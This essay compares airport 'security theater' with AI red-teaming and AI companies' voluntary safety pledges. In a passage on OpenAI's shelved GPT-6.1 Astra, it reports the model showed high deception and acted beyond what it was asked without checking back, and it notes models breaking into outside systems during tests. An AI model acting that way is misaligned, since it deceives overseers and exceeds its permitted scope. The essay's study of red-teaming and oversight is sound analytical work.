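# Security theater as an analogy for superficial AI safety commitments

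## What did Bruce Schneier mean by security theater?

Security theater is a measure that makes people feel more secure while doing little or nothing to protect them. Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer and writer on security, coined the term after the attacks of September 11, 2001. *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026) reports that he aimed it at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress created in November 2001 to screen passengers at US airports. Critics have since applied it to many other things, including the testing of AI models and the safety promises of AI companies. The term is nearly always an accusation, and Schneier mostly used it that way. But he also wrote a defense of security theater, and the conditions he put on that defense make the term more useful than a plain insult.

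Schneier started out in the mathematics of codes and moved on to computers, then networks, then the locks, guards and ID checks of ordinary life, which he thinks obey the same principles. Schneier (2003), in *Beyond Fear*, wrote for people who had to live with the new checks and had no way of judging them. In the opening chapter, *All Security Involves Trade-offs*, he puts five questions to any security measure:

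1. What does it protect? Securing one airplane is a different problem from securing a whole country against terrorism.
2. What are the risks? Who would attack, how and why, and what would follow if they succeeded?
3. How well does the measure reduce those risks, in real use against real attackers?
4. What new risks does it bring?
5. What does it cost, in money but also in time, convenience, privacy or freedom?

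The final judgment is whether the drop in risk (question 3) outweighs the new risks (question 4) and the costs (question 5) combined, so a measure can reduce risk and still not be worth having.

The opening question, what to protect, seems simple, but the answer affects whether a security measure is worthwhile. After Richard Reid boarded a flight to Miami with explosives in his shoes, the federal government began making passengers remove theirs at checkpoints in 2006, according to Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025). If the goal is to protect an airplane from a shoe bomb, looking inside shoes may well help. If the goal is to protect the public from terrorism, the attacker moves the explosive to another garment or goes to a shopping mall instead, and the country has gained very little security.

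Airport security can also do considerable harm. Schneier (2012), in *Economist Debates*, put the average extra wait at US airports in 2004 at 19.5 minutes per person, a loss of $10 billion a year, and attributed 500 additional road deaths a year to people who chose to drive rather than fly. Those deaths fall under question 4, although few people would think to count them there.

### Feeling and reality

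Schneier thinks the word "security" covers both a reality and a feeling. The reality is how likely harm is, given the measures in place. The feeling is how safe people believe they are, and they can feel more or less safe than they really are. *The Feeling and Reality of Security*, a 2008 essay, describes two ways to make people feel safer. A government can make them safer and hope they notice, or it can make them feel safer without making them any safer and hope they don't notice.

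People often fail to notice that a security measure doesn't work because they have too few examples to go on. A town that buys a useless burglar alarm will soon find out from its crime figures. But if a country buys a useless defense against terrorism and has no attacks before or after, nobody can tell it from a defense that worked. Strong emotion makes the mistake even harder to correct.

Schneier's definition of security theater shifted a little over the years, from purpose to effect. Schneier (2007), in *In Praise of Security Theater*, calls it security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". Schneier (2009), in *Beyond Security Theater*, drops the purpose and describes measures that make people feel more secure without improving security at all. A measure's purpose and effect can differ. Well-meaning people often push for useless measures, as Schneier had already acknowledged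 in *Beyond Fear*, and a measure meant for show may turn out to do some good. Effect seems the better thing to argue about, because outsiders can sometimes check it but mostly have to guess at motives.

Schneier's clearest airport example, which fits both definitions, is the National Guard troops who stood in US airports in the months after the attacks. They had no bullets in their guns and lacked the training to be useful at the checkpoint. The limit on liquids is a less clear case. In the *Economist* debate against Kip Hawley, a former head of the TSA, Schneier mocked the idea that a 400 ml bottle is dangerous but becomes safe when the traveler pours it into four 100 ml bottles. Still, limiting bottle sizes or checking shoes does somewhat hinder one particular attack. Schneier's deeper complaint is that such rules target too specific an attack.

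### Why leaders produce it

Schneier uses the term "movie-plot threat" for an overly specific attack scenario, such as terrorists using crop dusters or poisoning the milk supply. Vivid stories frighten people more than statistics do, and stories of attacks that have already happened frighten them even more. A frightened public wants action, and politicians who want to provide it naturally look to the last attack for ideas.

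By Schneier's account, screeners looked for guns and bombs, so the 2001 hijackers used box cutters. Screeners confiscated box cutters, so Reid hid explosives in his shoes. When screeners checked shoes, plotters turned to liquids, and when screeners confiscated liquids, Umar Abdulmutallab hid explosives in his underwear on a flight to Detroit in 2009. Abdulmutallab had spent 20 minutes in the lavatory preparing his bomb, and days later Schneier (2009) complained in *Is Aviation Security Mostly for Show?* about a new rule that kept passengers out of the restroom for the last 90 minutes of an international flight.

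Schneier counts hundreds of possible tactics and millions of possible targets, including five million commercial buildings in the United States, so blocking one combination barely changes the total risk if attackers can easily switch to another. He would rather spend the money on measures that work whatever the plot: intelligence, investigation and emergency response. Police in London arrested the liquid bombers of 2006 before they got to an airport, and would have caught them even if they had planned to use solids in a movie theater. But Arabic translators, detective work and quiet arrests don't look dramatic on television and win few votes. A leader who wants credit for acting therefore has a reason to choose a visible measure over a more effective one, and can do so in good faith.

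Roth (2015), the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the TSA, does not trust intelligence that far. In *TSA*, a statement to Congress, he points out that 17 of the 19 hijackers of 2001 were unknown to the intelligence agencies, and that the FBI had looked at one of the Boston Marathon bombers about two years before the attack and judged him no threat. Roth acknowledges that intelligence stopped the liquid plot, which screening could not have detected, but he still sees no easy substitute for the checkpoint.

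Schneier would keep airport checkpoints at their pre-2001 level and add screening of checked bags and airport workers. He would also keep reinforced cockpit doors and passengers' awareness that they must fight back, the two changes since 2001 that he credits with real gains in security. So the dispute is about the other measures that the government has added.

### When theater helps

In 2007 Schneier visited friends with a newborn and noticed that every baby in the maternity ward wore a radio ankle tag that would set off an alarm if anyone carried the child through the doors. He calculated that a baby had about a 1-in-375,000 chance of being abducted, based on about 233 such abductions in the United States over 22 years and about 4 million births a year. Infant mortality was one in 145, so a baby was about 2,600 times as likely to die in infancy as to be abducted. The true gap was wider because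 abductions had dropped steeply in recent years, mostly thanks to hospital education programs.

The tags could do almost nothing for actual security because there was almost no risk left to reduce. Schneier approved of them anyway. Doctors kept taking the baby away for tests, which the parents found hard, and a cheap bracelet let them relax. They had felt less safe than they were, so the bracelet made their sense of safety more accurate.

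Schneier makes the same case for the seals on over-the-counter medicines, which were introduced after some notorious poisonings in the 1980s and which anyone with a syringe can defeat. He even makes it for the Guard troops with their empty guns, because a nervous public needed persuading that it was all right to fly. He also gives a legal reason for the bracelets. A jury looking at a weeping mother will not care about abduction rates, so the bracelets give the hospital real protection against lawsuits.

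Whether security theater helps therefore depends on how people's fear compares with the actual risk. When people fear a danger more than it warrants, theater can bring their fear in line with the risk, and they will make better decisions. When they already feel as safe as they are, or safer, more reassurance makes their sense of safety less accurate, and they may drop precautions they need. Even helpful theater is justified only if it costs little. Schneier thinks most of it isn't worth the cost, and that politicians and companies usually use it to avoid the hard work of making people secure.

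*Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* (Glaskowsky, 2008) describes hearing Schneier speak along these lines at the RSA Conference, a security industry event. Glaskowsky welcomed this as a change of mind, although the bracelet essay was already more than a year old. His own example was the airport checkpoint before 2001. He thought it did little to stop hijackers, but that many people would not have flown without it. He still called theater "a kind of fraud". He also reported a harder objection to answer, raised by the audience, that if the reassurance works and the danger then grows, people will still feel safe and underestimate the threat.

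The objection is strong because security theater changes only how safe people feel. A bracelet looks the same whether abductors take ten babies a year or a thousand, and when a harm is rare, it may take a long time for enough cases to accumulate for anyone to notice a change. Schneier's approval of the bracelet therefore holds only while somebody keeps counting abductions and is prepared to alarm the parents if the number rises.

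### Covert tests of the checkpoint

The most direct evidence of how much of the airport checkpoint is theater comes from covert tests, in which government staff pose as passengers and try to carry fake bombs or banned weapons past the screeners. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) cites officials briefed on one round of tests, who said screeners had failed 67 out of 70, or about 96 percent (most accounts say 95). In one test, the agent set off an alarm, but the screener who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

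Jeh Johnson, the secretary of homeland security, reassigned the TSA's acting head. He would not confirm the test figure because the department keeps such results secret, according to GBH's *Head of TSA reassigned after tests reveal security failures* (2015). The Week's *TSA chief replaced after dismal airport security findings* reports that he said such figures never look good out of context.

The famous figure therefore comes from a leak. The closest thing to an official version is Roth's testimony that November, which differs from the leak in places. Fishel and colleagues wrote of dozens of airports, but Roth said his office tested eight, of different sizes, with consistent results at all of them. He gave no failure rate but called the results "disappointing and troubling" and blamed the equipment, the procedures and the staff alike. His account also rebuts a standard excuse, which John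 Pistole, then head of the TSA, gave Congress in 2013 when he said that the government's testers were "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. Roth said his testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training.

The TSA also failed most of its tests in other years. Schneier (2015), in *Why are We Spending $7 Billion on TSA?*, lists failure rates of 91 percent at Newark in 2006 and 75 percent at Los Angeles in 2007. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, cite a source who said that screeners had failed more than half of a new round of tests, two years after the leak. Asked whether the failure rate was 80 percent, the source said that was in the ballpark, which would still be an improvement on 2015.

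Since then, the public has seen findings from covert tests but no figures. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, left the test results out of the public version of *Aviation Security*, its 2019 report on the TSA's own covert testing. Rahmanan notes that nine weaknesses found in such tests had still not been formally resolved in September 2018. The latest known round of tests led to a classified report in November 2025. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership.

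### Whether a leaky checkpoint still deters

Defenders of screening reply that it can be worthwhile even if it misses a lot, because attackers still risk being caught. Schneier himself makes this argument in *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints* (2015), repeating his 2008 view that screeners "just have to be good enough", since anyone they catch with a gun or a bomb will face the police. He considers a 20 percent miss rate tolerable, but not a 95 percent one.

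Suppose a plot needs four people to each carry a gun through security, and screeners catch or miss each of them independently. All four would get through about once in 600 attempts at a 20 percent miss rate, and about four times in five at a 95 percent miss rate.

When screeners find a knife or a bottle, by contrast, they take it away and let the passenger through, so an attacker can keep trying. Even if screeners caught nine bottles in ten, someone with ten attempts would have about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one through. Schneier concludes that screening for these items is useless unless it catches every one, which is probably his best argument against the limit on liquids.

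Jeffrey Price, who teaches aviation at Metropolitan State University of Denver, defended screening to Rahmanan. The United States began to screen all passengers and baggage in January 1973, and hijackings of American carriers fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973. Price also asks how anyone could count the attacks that screening prevented. Rahmanan cautions that screening does not explain the whole decline, but the decline was large even though the equipment was primitive. It is evidence for screening in general, which Schneier accepts, but not for the rules on shoes and liquids introduced three decades later.

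Covert tests are good evidence of how often a checkpoint misses a hidden weapon. Seventy trials is a small sample, but a checkpoint with a decent detection rate would almost never catch only three weapons in that many. The tests don't measure how many people would attack if there were no checkpoint, and Schneier and Hawley disagree about that. Schneier infers that very few people are trying, because there has been no successful terrorist attack on an American plane since 2001 despite years of failed tests. Hawley credited the security measures for the same record, which by 2012 included more than six billion safe arrivals.

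Schneier has the stronger argument, since screeners who miss nearly everything cannot have stopped many plots at the checkpoint. But deterrence depends on what attackers believe. The scanners and long lines may still deter an attacker who hasn't heard about the test results, at least until someone leaks the miss rate.

### Which rules have gone

The best-known post-2001 rule, which made travelers take off their shoes at airport screening, lasted almost twenty years. *Homeland Security ends mandatory shoe removal at airport screening* (Ali, 2025) reports that the department ended it at all US airports in July 2025. Kristi Noem, then its secretary, credited new technology and added layers of screening. She was explaining why the rule had become unnecessary, not admitting that it had never worked.

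CBS News reported in March 2026 that the department's covert testers had asked whether the shoes-on policy had outpaced the scanners' ability to detect threats in footwear. According to WTOP's *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its shoes on policy* (2026), the testers found that the scanners cannot screen shoes effectively, and Senator Tammy Duckworth called for a return to the old rule. If the testers are right, taking shoes off did close a gap, and "theater" was too strong a word for it. The rule may still not have been worth the trouble, since there are many other places to hide an explosive.

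The limit on liquids is still in force, although the shoe rule has ended. In September 2026, officials said some members of PreCheck, the TSA's expedited lane for travelers it considers low-risk, might soon be able to carry a full water bottle through, according to CBS News' *Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles*. Other liquids in carry-on bags must still be in containers of 3.4 ounces (100 ml) or less.

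## Is red-teaming of AI models security theater?

The covert tests that embarrassed the TSA were red-teaming, which means probing a system as an adversary would. With AI, critics have called red-teaming itself security theater, because companies and governments began to cite it as proof that a model was safe.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. American planners used red for the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to probe classified systems. An AI red team typically writes prompts to try to get a model to produce things it shouldn't, such as hate speech, private data or help with a weapon. The developer can then train the model further on the prompts that worked.

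Few people in AI had heard of red-teaming when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Within a year, leading AI companies had promised the White House they would do it, and President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that mentioned it eight times and told federal agencies to write guidelines for it. (Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.) Red-teaming was appealing because nobody knew how to prove that a model was safe, and hiring people to attack it before criminals did was an idea anyone could understand.

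### Six exercises and 104 papers

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) were among the first to make the charge in detail, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* The five Carnegie Mellon researchers pointed out that Biden's order did not specify which harms a red team should look for, who should be on it or what should happen to its findings. They classified 104 research papers and collected six exercises from public reports and news stories: Microsoft's test of Bing Chat, OpenAI's of GPT-4, DeepMind's of the early language model Gopher, Anthropic's tests of Claude 1 and Claude 2, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON.

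The six exercises differed in almost every way. One of Anthropic's was meant to find risks to national security, while most had a broader aim, such as finding "harmful" behavior. Some organizations ran a single round, and others used early results to decide where to look next. Two exercises went on for six or seven months before release, while crowdworkers and conference volunteers got about 30 to 50 minutes per task. Some testers with limited time kept returning to easy kinds of attack, so harder ones may have gone completely untested.

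Reporting was just as uneven. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful output. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from one of its exercises, but no organization gave the full cost of its testing, which outsiders would need to know before attempting their own.

Feffer and colleagues found a different problem in the research papers. They think researchers have their priorities wrong, because 69 papers dealt only with risks people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with risks nobody finds acceptable, such as leaks of private data. But these counts depend on how they classified the risks, and they counted bomb-making instructions as a disputed one.

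As a remedy, "Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" offers a bank of questions. Before the exercise, the organizers should say which version of the model they are testing, which threat they are considering, how much risk is acceptable and what would count as success. During it, they should record who is on the team, what incentives the members have and whether their resources match a real attacker's. Afterward, they should say who will see the report, who is responsible for the fixes and how anyone will check that they work. A company that published its answers would be harder to accuse of theater, since outsiders could see what it had left untested.

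The paper's conclusion is milder than its subtitle. Feffer and colleagues say that red-teaming may be valuable, and that companies may be using it effectively behind closed doors. They say that "gestures towards red-teaming" as a panacea for every possible risk "verge on security theater". In all six cases, red-teaming had exposed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. In Schneier's terms, red-teaming somewhat improves the reality of security, but it becomes a problem when people let it improve the feeling of security much more. A developer can avoid this by claiming less for its tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, places alignment testing alongside sealed-off research environments, safeguards that block misuse, and monitoring.

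### Reassurance and the choice of threat

In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Microsoft researchers Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) study red-teaming as a kind of labor. They observe that it eases the fears of the public, governments and financial stakeholders, and that companies often advertise it when they launch a product. OpenAI, for instance, featured it prominently on the launch page for its video generator Sora. They attribute the worry that red-teaming is security theater to others, and they also give a commercial reason for companies to test in earnest. Business customers want chatbots that don't make things up, so the first company to get its models under control could capture the market.

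That incentive mostly applies to failures that customers can see. A chatbot that invents a refund policy will soon bring complaints. Cases of a chatbot helping with a biological weapon would be much rarer. Customers cannot tell a model that reliably refuses such requests from one that nobody has tested thoroughly, and neither would lose many sales.

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), security studies researchers at Charles University in Prague, are more suspicious. In *Security practices in AI development*, they see red-teaming as a routine that lets companies make safety claims the test can't support. They think it can become "mere security theater" because it is so adjustable. Each exercise starts from a threat model, a description of who might attack and what harm might follow, and people with different ideas of safety will write different ones. They don't accuse companies of picking easy threats,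 but a company could choose one its model will withstand, and readers of the results can't tell unless the company publishes its choice.

They also argue that even if testers chose the threat honestly, they could not guarantee that a model is safe. Even a simple computer program with 30 yes-or-no branches can have more than a billion possible paths, too many to test, so testers have to sample some and infer the rest. Language models have the same problem. If testers send a model 3,000 randomly chosen prompts and get no harmful answers, they can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 prompts. For a model that answers ten million prompts a day, that could still mean up to 10,000 failures a day. This estimate also assumes that the test prompts resemble those the model will meet in use, whereas attackers look for unusual ones.

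No sample of tests can prove an AI model safe. This is a good argument against promising a guarantee, but a poor one for calling red-teaming theater. Tests can't prove an airport checkpoint safe either, and finding some flaws is still useful if somebody fixes them.

### What happens after a failure

Red-teaming protects people only if its results can change what someone does. Majumdar and colleagues say that red-teaming is "merely a performative exercise" without a process for turning findings into fixes and checking those fixes.

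By that standard, the early record was poor. Feffer and colleagues found that developers had not fixed most of the flaws that outside researchers reported. In a rare exception, OpenAI changed ChatGPT to curb a flaw that made it reveal training data, but only after the researchers published their findings, 90 days after first telling the company. None of the six exercises led to a decision not to release the model. An internal team's conflicting interests may keep it from ever recommending that, and an external team often can't enforce such a recommendation.

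Still, zero out of six is weak evidence. If red-teaming stopped one model in four, six in a row would get through about 18 percent of the time. The cases also came from public reports, and a company that quietly dropped a model would have had little reason to publish a report about it.

In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI says it retests the model against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) found in earlier rounds. It also describes an alignment evaluation, which checks whether the model behaves as its developers intend and can block a model even from use inside the company. At least as described, this is the kind of process Majumdar and colleagues ask for.

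Tests had already slowed OpenAI's Astra model once. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model. The company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. This may have been the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model over such concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI launched the model less than four weeks after the first report, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

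OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but scrapped the release because its researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Beaumont (2026) adds in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh that ability against the unauthorized behavior.

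This decision is the best evidence against calling such tests theater, and the six early cases included none like it. OpenAI gave up a planned launch, while a company that wanted only the appearance of safety could have kept quiet and released the model. OpenAI had some reason to want good publicity, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. But the Journal broke the story before the company confirmed it, which makes a staged gesture less likely.

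The case is only a limited defense of red-teaming. The faults were in the model's own conduct, whereas red teams often look for what a hostile user could get out of it. Biden's order defined red-teaming broadly enough to cover both, but someone with a narrower definition could accept the GPT-6.1 decision and still doubt red-teaming. The delay was also short, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). The shelved model proves that a bad result can stop a release at OpenAI, but nobody outside the company knows how often it releases a model despite one.

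### Who controls publication

Outside evaluators could help answer whether red-teaming is security theater, if they have enough access and can publish what they find. They usually can't stop a release, so they apply pressure mainly by publishing. The best-known failure rate for airport screening became public only through a leak. Two AI companies have recently given outsiders more freedom to publish, on different terms.

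In October, Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

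So both companies have given up the power to suppress a whole report but kept some power over its contents. OpenAI's right to ask for delays matters because a warning published after a launch can't influence it. Redactions can matter just as much. When METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. That may well be a good reason, but readers then have to trust METR's judgment on evidence they can't see, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's.

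### Ineffective or unmeasured

People who call a measure theater presume that somebody knows its effect is small. Covert tests give a rough miss rate for airport checkpoints, but many AI tests have no such figure. A red team can list only the flaws it found, and nobody knows how much harm fixing them prevented.

AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* recalls that until mid-2025 the leading companies said their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities, and argues that their test reports didn't support this. That doesn't show that the models were dangerous. Four companies then began to say that their strongest models might have such capabilities, and that safeguards would prevent misuse. AI Lab Watch thought OpenAI and Anthropic had published decent evidence that their safeguards were robust. Google DeepMind's report had almost no information about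 its own. Readers of the report couldn't tell whether DeepMind's safeguards were just as good, so they could fairly call them unmeasured but would be guessing if they called them theater.

The two criticisms require different remedies. If a measure doesn't work, the developer should drop it and spend the money elsewhere. If nobody knows whether it works, the developer should find out. Until then, the developer should not offer it as proof of safety, because people may feel safer than the evidence warrants, even if the measure later turns out to work.

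Whether red-teaming is security theater can be tested, at least in part. The airport tests produced a failure rate because the testers knew how many fake weapons they were carrying. A developer could likewise train known flaws into a copy of a model and count how many its red team finds. This would give a miss rate for red-teaming, though it would reveal little about kinds of flaws that nobody had thought to plant.

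## Are AI companies' voluntary safety commitments security theater?

Red-teaming was also the first of eight voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. These were public promises that no law obliged the companies to make or keep. They also promised to share information about risks, guard their models against theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and help people recognize AI-generated audio and images. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

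In September 2023, companies also began to publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that describe which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Sixteen companies agreed to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published frameworks. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies must keep risks below thresholds they set in advance and give the work enough staff and money.

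AI companies have made safety promises more frequently since the summer of 2026, when several admitted that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. On September 29, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee them all. Trump called the pact "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball).

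The Paris Call followed on November 9. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signers, while Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counts six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that agreed to ten more principles in December, after King Charles invited the industry to a meeting in Scotland. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed at least five such documents in under three and a half years.

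### Vague, broken and ineffective promises

A safety commitment can fail because it is too vague to break, because the company breaks it, or because the company keeps it and nobody is any safer. Vague and ineffective commitments resemble security theater. They can reassure people indefinitely, since nobody will ever catch the company breaking its word. A broken commitment is less like security theater, because it might have protected people if the company had kept it, and once the breach becomes public, people rightly feel less safe.

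The Paris Call contains both vague and definite promises. Developers promise to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let in an outside evaluator could continue to refuse without breaking this promise. But developers also promise to build mechanisms that can shut down the models they control, even during training and internal use, and an inspector could check this by asking for a demonstration. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, told reporters that the declaration lacks teeth, and it does not set any shared limit on risk.

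The pact with Trump looks firmer because it calls for an outside auditor. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An auditor with a narrow enough brief will find very little. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the pact "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation. Within two months of signing, Anthropic and OpenAI did announce closer access for outside evaluators, though they may have planned it anyway.

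### How sixteen companies kept their word

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did the fullest check on any of these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company does internal red-teaming or has a program to detect insider threats. They scored all 16 signers only on what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports.

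The 16 companies scored an average of 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, with 13.3 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their red-teaming covered every risk named in the commitment. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

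Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results. They differ because Palantir has a zero in the text and 100 percent in the score table. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

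A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may guard its weights well without saying so, since describing its defenses could help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Some of the companies with zeros also barely develop models of their own, so they may have had few weights to guard.

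High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92.2 percent on labeling AI-generated audio and images, partly because half of them made no models that produce either and got the points automatically. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined the same government consortium. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

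So the study measures disclosure much better than it measures safety. It also can't separate what companies did because of their promises from what they would have done anyway. For example, all 16 companies described what their models can do, which they also do to sell them. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a promise, companies publicly report what they did about each part of it and whether they changed anything. These reports would help identify promises that companies kept without doing anything new.

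The study is better evidence that the commitments are vague. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on only 75.6 percent of the 480 judgments, even though they had the same documents and had worked on the criteria together. They disagreed largely because the wording was ambiguous. A member of the public is unlikely to be able to tell whether a company has kept its promise to "protect children".

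The July 2023 version of the voluntary commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. Under a literal reading, a company that released only weaker models had promised nothing about them. The September version fixed this by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best.

### The retreat from pausing

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a broader scope. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, including survey answers from five of them. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, which they could weight as they chose. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek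 and Mistral failed.

These grades are judgments by people with strict standards, and a few of the indicators have little to do with how safe a model is. For instance, companies can raise their grades by answering the institute's survey or endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The specific findings are more useful than the grades. xAI has no procedure that connects crossing a danger threshold to a decision about releasing the model, and OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. A threshold with no consequences is about as close to security theater as a safety framework can get, because it looks like a limit but doesn't restrict what the company does.

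The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost".

Some of the four companies justified the change by pointing to their competitors. This is a serious argument, because if one developer stops and the others carry on, the dangerous model still gets built, perhaps by someone less careful. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, but, according to the Future of Life Institute, only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. Neither company has said what would trigger a pause or who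 would decide when it ends.

These conditions may never be met, so a company can promise to pause under them with little risk of having to do it. The old pledge at least set terms that the company could fail to meet. But a company that openly withdraws a pledge can no longer use it to reassure people, and one interested only in appearances might have kept the pledge and ignored it. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the Center for AI Safety organized a statement in November that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organizers cited the February decision. Public promises evidently affect a company's reputation, but that wasn't enough to make Anthropic keep this one.

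### Six weeks' delay for two or three days

Nine months after giving up its pledge, Anthropic did delay its next model. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

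In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project modeled the training delay. Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of waiting.

The delay may still be expensive. Schneier and Sanders's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argued in August that a frontier model loses its value within months, as soon as a newer one appears. Six weeks could be a large part of the time Anthropic has to earn its money back. But the delay can have little effect on dangerous capabilities, probably because Anthropic's researchers keep finding improvements on smaller models and can apply them when the big training run starts, and because other developers don't wait.

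An expensive safety measure is good evidence that a company is serious, but little evidence that the measure works. For example, the airport checks that Schneier wanted to drop were also expensive.

The forecast doesn't show that the delay is theater, though. The forecasters estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, while Amodei said the time was for making the next model safer. If Anthropic's engineers spend the six weeks making the weights harder to steal, people will be safer even if the model arrives only three days late. Anthropic could let outsiders judge this by publishing what it fixed.

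### Schneier on Anthropic's motives

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding security flaws in software that the company would not release it to the public. Instead, it let selected companies use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products. Restricting a powerful tool to users who meet set criteria is called managed access.

In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, Schneier suspected that Anthropic was taking credit for a restriction it had to impose anyway, because Mythos was very expensive to run and the company didn't seem to have the resources for a general release. He suggested that hinting at capabilities without proving them was also a good way "to juice the company's valuation." He pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use, about as capable as Mythos.

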